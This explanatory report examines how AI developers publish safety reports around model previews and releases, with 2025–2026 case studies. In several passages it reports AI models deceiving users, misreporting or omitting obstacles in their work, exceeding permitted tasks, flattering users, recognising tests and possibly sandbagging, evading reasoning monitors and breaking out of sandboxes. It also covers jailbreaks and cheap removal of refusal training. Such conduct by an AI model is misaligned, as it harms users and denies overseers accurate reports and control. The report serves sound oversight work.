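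The reasoning is weaker here than it was for Google's speech models, because the new model was stronger in some respects. handyai reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also did better at using software tools, though worse on two tests of reasoning. Command-line and tool skills are useful in a cyberattack, so the lower reasoning scores are only limited reassurance about the model's safety.

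Google partly dealt with this problem by running additional cybersecurity tests, since earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold. It found that the new model remained below the critical level but did not publish the test scores, which would have mattered most to a sceptical reader.

To find the details, that reader has to go from the Gemini 3.5 Flash card to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, and from there to the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, which was published six months before Gemini 3.5 Flash came out. Reusing old material saves work, but the developer should state in the newest card which of the old conclusions it has checked again.

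### Why page counts mislead

Journalists and critics often cite the length of a safety report because it is easy to measure, but length is not very informative, as the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison shows. The comparison covers each company's main document for one model, and some of those documents also cover a sibling model.

| Document | Total pages | Pages on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
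| Claude Opus 4 system card | 122 | 36 |
| OpenAI o3 system card | 31.5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 technical report | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 model card | 14.5 | 1 |

DeepSeek's report was longer than Google's card but did not cover safety evaluations. Meta's card was almost as long as Google's but had one page on severe risks, compared with Google's eight. The institute also looked for human or AI baselines, quantitative results and a rating under the company's safety framework, which are better signs of quality than length.

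Developers also differ in how they divide the material between documents. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has eight numbered pages, fewer than half as many as the expanded card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google put the detailed results in a separate framework report. The shorter card therefore does not mean that Google had become less open.

A sentence about an unfinished test is easy to miss in a 122-page report, and few customers will read all of it. A short summary of the main results, the checkpoints and the gaps would help most readers, provided the full evidence is available to those who want to check it.

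### What the two indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. They asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI.

IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Among companies that also took part in 2024, Google lost 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, and Meta lost 29, half its score.

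The index covers the whole process of building and selling a model, and 34 of its indicators concern resources such as training data, labour and computing power. A company can therefore score well without publishing good safety reports. For example, it could be very open about its data but publish little about cyberattacks. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers also scored considerably better, so some of the gap between IBM and xAI may reflect willingness to take part.

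The findings about tests are more useful for safety reports than the totals. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the training data included the test questions, a developer could mistake memorized answers for ability. The researchers do not expect market pressure to fix many of these gaps.

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) also reports the drop in the average score between 2024 and 2025, citing Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. This is the same measurement repeated, so it is not separate evidence of decline.

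The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' safety practices more broadly. Reviewers give each company a letter grade, using evidence such as the comparison of reports above and the companies' survey answers. Expert reviewers can consider things that a yes-or-no indicator misses, such as the quality of a test. But their judgements are harder for outsiders to reproduce, and a single grade reflects much besides a company's reports.

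In the July 2026 edition, no company scored above C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. This is consistent with the improvement in publication dates, because a company can publish on the day of release while promising less about which results would make it stop.

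### Reasons for delay and secrecy

Developers have several reasons for publishing late or leaving things out, and some are better than others.

A developer can publish a dated safety report on the current checkpoint of a preview model and add to it later. Because a preview is unfinished, the report may soon be out of date. Google, for example, replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after about six weeks. But people were using the March version during those weeks, and its risks did not depend on what Google planned to release next. Google revised the model card within days of the new version and marked which results were new.

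Developers have good reason to withhold results that could help an attacker, and the White House and Seoul commitments both allowed for this. A report should not include a working exploit, a reliable jailbreak or the model's best answers about a weapon. But this risk rarely justifies leaving out the whole subject. Google, for example, published how many hacking challenges Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved and described its weapons results in general terms, without giving instructions.

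Test questions can also lose their value once they are public, because they may end up in a later model's training data. Google withholds some of its prompts even from the team that builds the model, so that the team cannot train the model to do well on them. A developer can still publish the number of questions, their subjects and a few harmless examples.

Companies also cite commercial secrecy, which the Seoul commitments partly protected. Secrecy could justify withholding details of a model's design or training data, but it is a poor reason to withhold the dates of a test, the checkpoint used or the number of attempts, since a competitor gains almost nothing from these.

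By early November, Google's list had 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, including cards for speech and image versions. Writing a full report for each would take staff time away from testing. In 2025 Bankston worried that Google's promise of one fuller report per model family would leave specialised versions without safety results of their own. Google has since given many of these versions separate cards, but those cards can rely heavily on results for another model.

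The time needed to write a report is a weaker excuse for publishing nothing at release. Google's council reviewed safety data before it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the company already had some results and some kind of summary. A few pages published on 25 March, identifying the checkpoint, listing the tests completed and still under way, and giving the reason for going ahead, would have answered much of the criticism. If the council lacked the evidence to fill those pages, it had a reason to delay the model.

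## Updates, withdrawals and open weights after a preview

A safety report describes one checkpoint of a model, with a particular set of safeguards and users. Any of these can change within weeks of a preview. The developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools, replace a filter, give many more people access or publish the weights. After each change, the developer has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

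### Choosing what to test again

When a developer changes a model after a preview, it can repeat all its tests, repeat some of them or rely on the old report. To choose, it can check which important results in the old report the change could have altered. If there are none, the old report is enough. If there are some, the developer repeats those tests. It needs to repeat all the tests if the change could affect most of the results, if the developer cannot tell which ones are affected, or if it is about to publish the weights.

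| What changed | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model further | Refusals, honesty and other behaviour, plus any dangerous capability that the training could have improved |
| The model got new tools or more computing power for each answer | Capabilities with the new set-up, and behaviour during long tasks |
| The developer replaced a filter or classifier | Resistance to jailbreaks, and how often the filter blocks harmless requests |
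| More people, or different people, got access | Rare failures, monitoring, and safety for groups the preview left out |
| The developer is about to publish the weights | Everything, including what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards |

If a test result was close to a capability threshold, the developer should repeat the test even after a small change to the model. It should also record its reason for skipping any test. California's SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and the developer may have to defend its choice. Google applies similar reasoning in its shortened assessments of later model versions, but these mainly cover dangerous capabilities and may miss changes in behaviour that occur without any gain in capability.

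A larger audience means more failures even if the model stays the same. If a model fails badly in one conversation in a million, a preview with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing such a failure. A public release with 100 million conversations a week would produce about 100 of them weekly. The earlier capability scores remain valid, but a failure rate that was tolerable in the preview may be too high for the public release.

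### How OpenAI documents its changes

In its documents from June to November 2026, OpenAI recorded changes in several ways. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) accompanied the restricted preview on 26 June. For the wider launch 13 days later, OpenAI published a new document with a change log, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In that card, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, and none as High for AI self-improvement.

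By August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions. Paying ChatGPT users got an updated model, while Codex (OpenAI's programming tool) and ChatGPT Work (a version of ChatGPT for professional tasks) kept the earlier one. OpenAI's update report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), identifies them by month of release. A customer who read only the model's name could have applied the August results to the July version.

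The August update also gave paying users a slider for how much effort the model puts into an answer. A setting like this can change what a model can do without changing its weights. Tests at the default setting may therefore underestimate the model's capabilities, so the most important tests should use the highest setting users can select.

The same split happened with the next generation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September to paying users of Work and Codex and through its API. Free users could reach Luna in the desktop app, but neither model was yet available in Chat, the ordinary chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Both models scored better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on OpenAI's alignment tests, which included checks for misleading claims about programming work. OpenAI chose difficult situations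 for these tests, so the scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

In October OpenAI brought GPT-6 to Chat, first for paying users and then for everyone else. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* cited OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 billion people a week for the potential audience. The models in Work and Codex did not change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the update report dated 7 October, suits this new audience well. Its contents list includes tests involving users under 18, health questions, mental-health conversations with adversarial simulated users, jailbreaks over several turns, hallucinations, obedience to restrictions and deceptive answers. Some of these subjects come up constantly in a general chatbot but may never come up for a programmer using Codex.

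The update also lets GPT-6 reply with buttons, forms and interactive charts, and start answering before it has finished reasoning. Tests that score only finished text may miss problems in interactive elements or in partial answers that the model later corrects. Developers who add features like these need tests that use them.

Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI claims GPT-6 resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful to people who used the older model in Chat. Checking whether the September results for GPT-6 Sol still hold requires comparing the September and October versions of that model.

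OpenAI chose other formats later that autumn:

- On 26 October it documented a model called GPT-6.1 Terra in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The contents list has its own tests of jailbreaks, health answers and alignment, so OpenAI did not simply borrow the behaviour results for Astra.
- Four days later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covered a model for the life sciences. It lists new tests of biological and chemical capabilities, including virology, as well as sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Training a model for biology could increase exactly the abilities that the older tests measured, so new tests were necessary.
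- On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered a new version of Astra and Sol, with a full capability assessment and a section on internal deployment.

A report may also need correcting when the model has not changed. OpenAI revised the alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publishing it. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training and added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. The change log shows readers of the first version that the evidence was more limited than it had seemed.

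### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can cause problems even if it doesn't make a model more capable. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. On 28 April OpenAI began withdrawing the update, a process that took about a day. It later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

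OpenAI published a detailed account on 2 May. The update had passed the company's standard offline evaluations, and users in small trials comparing it with the old version seemed to like it. The usual checks for severe risks had also found no reason to stop the release. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the good scores and user reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

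The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked useful. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user trials had a similar flaw, because people often like being agreed with, and votes on a comparison site such as Arena would not have fixed it.

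OpenAI responded by deciding that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if they couldn't be measured precisely. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some updates first. It also planned to announce even subtle updates, because it had not expected this one to matter much.

A model needs new behaviour tests after further training, even when its capability scores barely change. A developer that had looked only for new dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to re-test GPT-4o. It also helps to keep the previous version ready to restore, as OpenAI did.

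### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release, although the model had not changed. On 12 June 2026, the company received a government directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that day that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

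The restriction applied only to some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

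Anthropic then tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked as a precaution. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the company had seen no evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak.

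Because the weights stayed the same, Anthropic did not need to repeat its capability tests. It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it tested. To be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%, it would have needed to block about 300 independent attempts in a row, or test more if any got through. The figure applies only to this technique, so attackers might still succeed with another.

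According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's view is better evidence than the company's opinion alone, but it is reported only by Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

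The suspension is hard to blame on skipped government testing. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that Anthropic had followed a voluntary government review and added guardrails in response to its feedback. But the company and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

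- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has invited researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the testers. A severity scale would be most useful if, before a release, developers and officials agreed on the scale and on which scores justify a new filter and which justify taking the model offline.

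### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done or went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

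NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. It also reports that Astra tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. The two results may be related, since a model that persists longer has more chances to use a tool it should not, but OpenAI has not confirmed a link.

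A check of dangerous capabilities alone might not have stopped the model. The reported reasons for stopping it concern behaviour, and OpenAI had already released a model it rated Critical for cybersecurity once it considered the safeguards sufficient. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why relying on an old report is risky, because a newer version of a model can behave worse than the previous one. OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained both models with methods similar to Astra's. That is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but only tests of Sol and Luna can confirm it.

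The case is good evidence that internal testing can stop a commercially important release, but weaker evidence about how strict the tests are. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without the scores and the required standard, outsiders cannot tell how far Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

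OpenAI continued with other models in the generation, publishing the safety addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later and the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. In November it described a process that requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. If OpenAI published the two failed tests alongside GPT-6.2's results on them, readers would be able to see whether it had fixed the problem during the delay.

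### Why publishing the weights needs a separate decision

OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o, and Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5, because both models ran on servers the companies controlled. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a better version but cannot make users switch to it.

Most of the protections around a hosted model also stay behind on the developer's servers.

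| Protection | Does it work on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | At first, but the user can train it away |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Only if the user installs them and leaves them on |
| Vetting and blocking of users | No |
| Monitoring for misuse | Only by whoever runs the copy |
| Corrections and withdrawal | No, unless the user chooses to update or delete it |

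Fable 5's new classifier is separate from the model. If Anthropic published the weights, a user could run the model without the classifier, and nothing would redirect dangerous requests to Opus 4.8. A test showing that the hosted service blocks a request more than 99% of the time would provide very little evidence about how the downloaded model behaves.

A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training, but that training is easy to undo. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the company could have screened the examples or closed the account, but it could not do either for a model running on someone else's computer.

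The developer should therefore test the weights as an attacker would use them, by removing the model's refusals, adding suitable tools, training it further on dangerous subjects and then measuring what it can do.

OpenAI had planned a summer 2025 release for its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July, Sam Altman postponed it for a second time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, pointing out that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August.

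OpenAI had trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It did not reach the High threshold in either field, and it did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3. It might add slightly to what users could already do in biology with existing open models. OpenAI published these results with the release. The method addresses the right question, and although it depends on the testers' skill, OpenAI knew more about training its models than most attackers would.

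### Using a hosted preview as a test period

A developer can first offer a model on its own servers and publish the weights later. In the meantime, it can study real use, collect jailbreaks and give outside evaluators time to work, and it can still decide not to publish. This is a real test period only if the hosted checkpoint is the one the developer plans to publish, and if evaluators can test it without filters and train it further. The developer should also decide in advance which results would stop it from publishing the weights.

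A hosted preview with strict filters may give misleading evidence about the risks of releasing the model's weights. If the filters block every dangerous request, the logs will contain few signs of what the model could do without them. Misuse during the preview could also be low because serious attackers are waiting for the weights.

Mistral, a French developer, followed this order with Mistral Large 4. It opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026, and the weights were reportedly due on 27 October. That leaves outside evaluators at most 15 working days, compared with the 20 that the EU Code suggests, and Mistral would need some of those 15 days to act on their findings.

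Mistral has signed the Code. If Large 4 poses systemic risk under the EU AI Act, the company had to complete its assessment before offering the hosted version on the European market. The three weeks could therefore add to that assessment but not replace it. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the full version in August. Four months is ample time for testing, but how much that testing protects the public depends on who holds the weights. A preview that people can download is a final release of that checkpoint. Safety results published with the later version may help users decide whether to switch, but they come too late to inform the release of the earlier weights.

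The same applies to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For any of these models, a reader needs the dates of the first hosted access, the first download and the first safety results. A safety report published on the day the weights can first be downloaded would be prompt for a hosted model, but with open weights it leaves no time for anyone outside the company to find a mistake before the release becomes permanent.

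### What governments can find out afterwards

Government institutes can test downloadable models without the developer's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that were already public. When its testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. As an agent, it was also about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from the user's task.

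CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, so the comparison was not entirely disinterested. But the differences are large, and other researchers could download the same model and check them. They cannot do this with a hosted model after the developer retires it.

DeepSeek had released R1-0528 about four months before the evaluation, so users could be warned about the weaknesses, but the model could not be recalled. If an institute tested a hosted preview first, it could report the same weaknesses while the developer still had time to fix them. However, training the model to refuse more reliably would limit misuse by people who run their own copy only until someone removed the refusals. The developer would therefore have to decide whether the underlying capability was safe to publish at all.

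Developers often answer that question by comparing a model with those already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Anthropic did with the Amazon technique. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, one more adds little danger. But each published model raises the level for the next comparison, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one that no developer had to justify. A fixed capability threshold avoids this but can block a release that would make little practical difference, so developers should report results against both the threshold and the available models.

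## Checking a release step by step, with three examples from late 2026

A journalist, customer or official can check much of a release from public documents, without access to the model. The developer's announcement is a good place to start, but the useful details are often in the safety report, launch-day news stories or an evaluator's own account.

### The seven steps

1. Date the first outside access. Look for partners, early testers and codenamed trials as well as the public launch.
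2. Date the safety report. If there are several documents, date each one and save a copy, because developers sometimes edit them.
3. Identify the checkpoint behind each important result, and check whether users received the same one.
4. Find out who tested the model, on what dates and with what access. For a new test of a much more capable model, compare the time with the EU Code's 20 working days.
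5. Compare the results with the developer's own thresholds, and copy the exact wording of each verdict. "Did not reach", "we believe it did not reach" and "cannot rule out" are different claims.
6. List the groups of users and the safeguards that apply to each. Look for test results with and without those safeguards.
7. Write down what is missing. Use "not disclosed" only if the full documents omit the point or the body that knows the answer has withheld it. Otherwise write "not established" and ask the developer.

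For step 6, good results without safeguards are not enough. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a model may seem safe only because it lacks dangerous skills, in which case nobody knows whether its safeguards would hold for a stronger successor.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement of 30 September 2026, described the model as "rolling out soon". The next day, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Google was already giving the model to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. So 30 September is the date to use for first outside access, though the actual date may be earlier, because Google also mentioned feedback from early testers, and some of them may have been outsiders who had the model before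 the announcement.

The first users learned from Google's public statements that the company was still adjusting the guardrails and that it believed releasing such capabilities safely required a phased approach. Google also said that internal and external red teams had tested its safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that monitors could stop the model when necessary. Help Net Security also relayed benchmark scores for finding and fixing software flaws, but did not report whether the model had reached any of Google's capability thresholds. Google may have told the Fairwind participants more in private.

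The full results came 13 days later, on 13 October, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217 pages, and a separate 14-page model card summarises the assessment of severe risks. A checker should date the card separately to find out whether the defenders already had Google's verdicts on 30 September or had to wait for both the verdicts and the evidence until the long report came out.

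If the defenders' access counts as a deployment under California's SB 53, a report was due by the time that access began. Google was collecting feedback on its guardrails, which supports applying the exception for evaluation, but it was also promoting Argon for repairing real software, which does not.

Google was adjusting the guardrails after the first users had access, so a reader should check whether each safeguard result describes the September set-up or a later one.

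To check for outside testing, a reader should start with the section on independent external tests on page 19 of Google's safety report, then turn to the chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which also discuss it. The reader should look there for testers' names, dates and levels of access, since a heading shows only that some outside testing took place.

Britain's AI minister confirmed that the UK AI Security Institute was testing Argon around 12 October. The institute's final results could therefore inform the wider release, but they came too late for the decision to give the first defenders access.

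Google also said on 30 September that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. That statement doesn't show whether officials had finished, or even started, the process before the defenders got the model. There is also no public list of the models designated under the June 2026 order.

Google's verdict on the thresholds appears in its executive summary, which the blog thezvi quotes at length. Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching three of them:

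- the first Critical Capability Level for cyberattacks, at which a model could significantly help people attempting high-impact attacks;
- the first Critical Capability Level for weapons of mass destruction, because of the biological information the model could provide;
- the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model could undermine or evade human oversight.

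A model can approach a level without reaching it, so anyone who reports that Argon crossed three thresholds is claiming more than Google did in that summary. A checker should instead quote the separate threshold assessments in the chapters on each risk. Google was more definite about AI research, where it found no significant acceleration of the whole research process, although some parts of the work were becoming automated.

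Outside reviewers have challenged this kind of verdict before. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's earlier argument that a model was unable to scheme, and raised new concerns about how far the argument applied and whether it could support a decision. Their review did not cover Argon, but it is a good reason to look for outside criticism of Google's conclusions about stealth.

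The Fairwind defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Everyone else had to wait for a more protected version, which would go first to paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) could suggest by its title that Google had removed every protection, but Help Net Security mentions only the cyber guardrails.

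So the version with the fewest cyber protections went to outsiders first. Google's jailbreak resistance results provide little evidence about the risk from that version. The relevant evidence is what the model can do without mitigations, how Google vetted the defenders and how closely it watched their accounts. Google describes the Fairwind Program starting on page 11 of the report.

Thezvi's post is commentary, but he read the documents closely. He welcomed the report's length but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also objected that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, apparently choosing whichever made Argon look better, most clearly on sycophancy. Readers can check this by comparing Argon with the same older model across all the results. Google said the report was long because fast-improving models call for more transparency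 and accountability. It had added assessments of automation in its own research, loss of control and the model's alignment.

Google had also announced Gemini 4 Carbon by early November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Carbon's benchmark scores next to those of Claude Fable 5.2. The scores don't show when outsiders first got access to Carbon or when Google published its safety results, so it is unclear whether Carbon repeated Argon's 13-day gap.

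### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and published its system card the same day. Access was wide from the start. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, lists ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and API customers as having access. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with performance and prices, so the system card is more useful for checking the release.

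The card also shows why it helps to save a copy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that on launch day OpenAI changed its wording about AI self-improvement from something that was coming to something that might happen one day. OpenAI keeps a change log for the card, and a reader who saved the first version can check whether the log records the edit.

OpenAI is unusually direct about which risk thresholds its models reached. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI released to outsiders that reached High for self-improvement. The tests for that rating included finding out why real research experiments had failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model released alongside Astra, got the same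 ratings except for self-improvement, where it was below High.

The outside testers did not all agree. OpenAI's own tests for the High level in biology showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found that some scores had risen and others had fallen. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but the security company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

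Thezvi suspects that Astra noticed the biology tests and held back. This is speculation, and the testers may have measured different skills. But OpenAI did find more signs of test awareness in the new model than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A low score on a dangerous task is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model that rarely recognises a test. To judge the disagreement, a reader needs to know whether the testers had the same checkpoint and tools, and whether each had a version without refusals.

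OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The checker has to find out whether each jailbreak score comes from before or after that adjustment. Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This matters to customers who rely on an agent's summary of a finished task, even though no threshold depends on it.

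At launch, OpenAI planned to offer Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals, under the name Daybreak Red, only to a small group it had separately approved. Other trusted users could get access for a particular field and purpose, with monitoring and limits on the most dangerous help. A security team therefore needs to know which configuration it has before applying the card's results to its own work.

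### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives 9 November as the release date, but some outsiders clearly had access earlier. A day after the launch, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quoted a Mozilla engineer who had already compared Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1 in searches for flaws. Denar's Macedonian report *Anthropic шокираше* says that selected partners had been using a preview of Fable 5.2 for some time. It gives no start date and would be weak evidence alone, but the Mozilla engineer's comparison also suggests early access.

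Denar quotes the system card in its launch story, so Anthropic must have published the card with the models or very soon afterwards. The delay was close to zero from the public launch, but longer for the early partners by an unknown number of days.

The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. METR thought it unlikely that this version could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, though it was uncertain. Testing a stronger version makes this result more reassuring, because the released model should be less able to do the work. The early version's greater strength doesn't help in judging the released model's behaviour, which later training can change.

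METR also relied partly on what Anthropic told it, including that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. A finding published under an outside evaluator's name may therefore rest partly on results the evaluator didn't measure.

The AI research threshold is the part of this release most worth checking. One of Anthropic's tests for it is whether its models double the speed of its overall AI progress. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it believed internal use of the model did not have that effect. Thezvi disputes this, citing an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier speed, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits.

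Those figures are consistent with Anthropic's belief that the true value is below 2, but they do not rule out 2. The same evidence would have counted as a warning under the "cannot rule out" wording that Google used for Argon. The blog also cites METR's estimate of about 1.9 times for AI research inside Anthropic, but that estimate is for a newer internal model, so it is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2.

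But the day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing that American companies make before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. This is compatible with the system card because the policy applies where the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. Still, a journalist who read only the system card would have had an outdated answer within a day. When a company is about to sell shares, a check of its release should include its investor filings.

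Like their predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. When Fable blocks a high-risk request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it is about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers it if it is about biology. Vetted users can access Mythos 5.2, and Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity verification programme can also use it through Claude Security, a code-scanning product. That product may limit what they can do with the model, so a checker should ask whether it does and how.

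In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The new filters may wrongly block fewer harmless requests, or they may miss more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a reader would need the results of attacks on both versions to confirm this.

Anthropic also tested whether the model would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That drop is too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3%, but its difference from Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios and means little.

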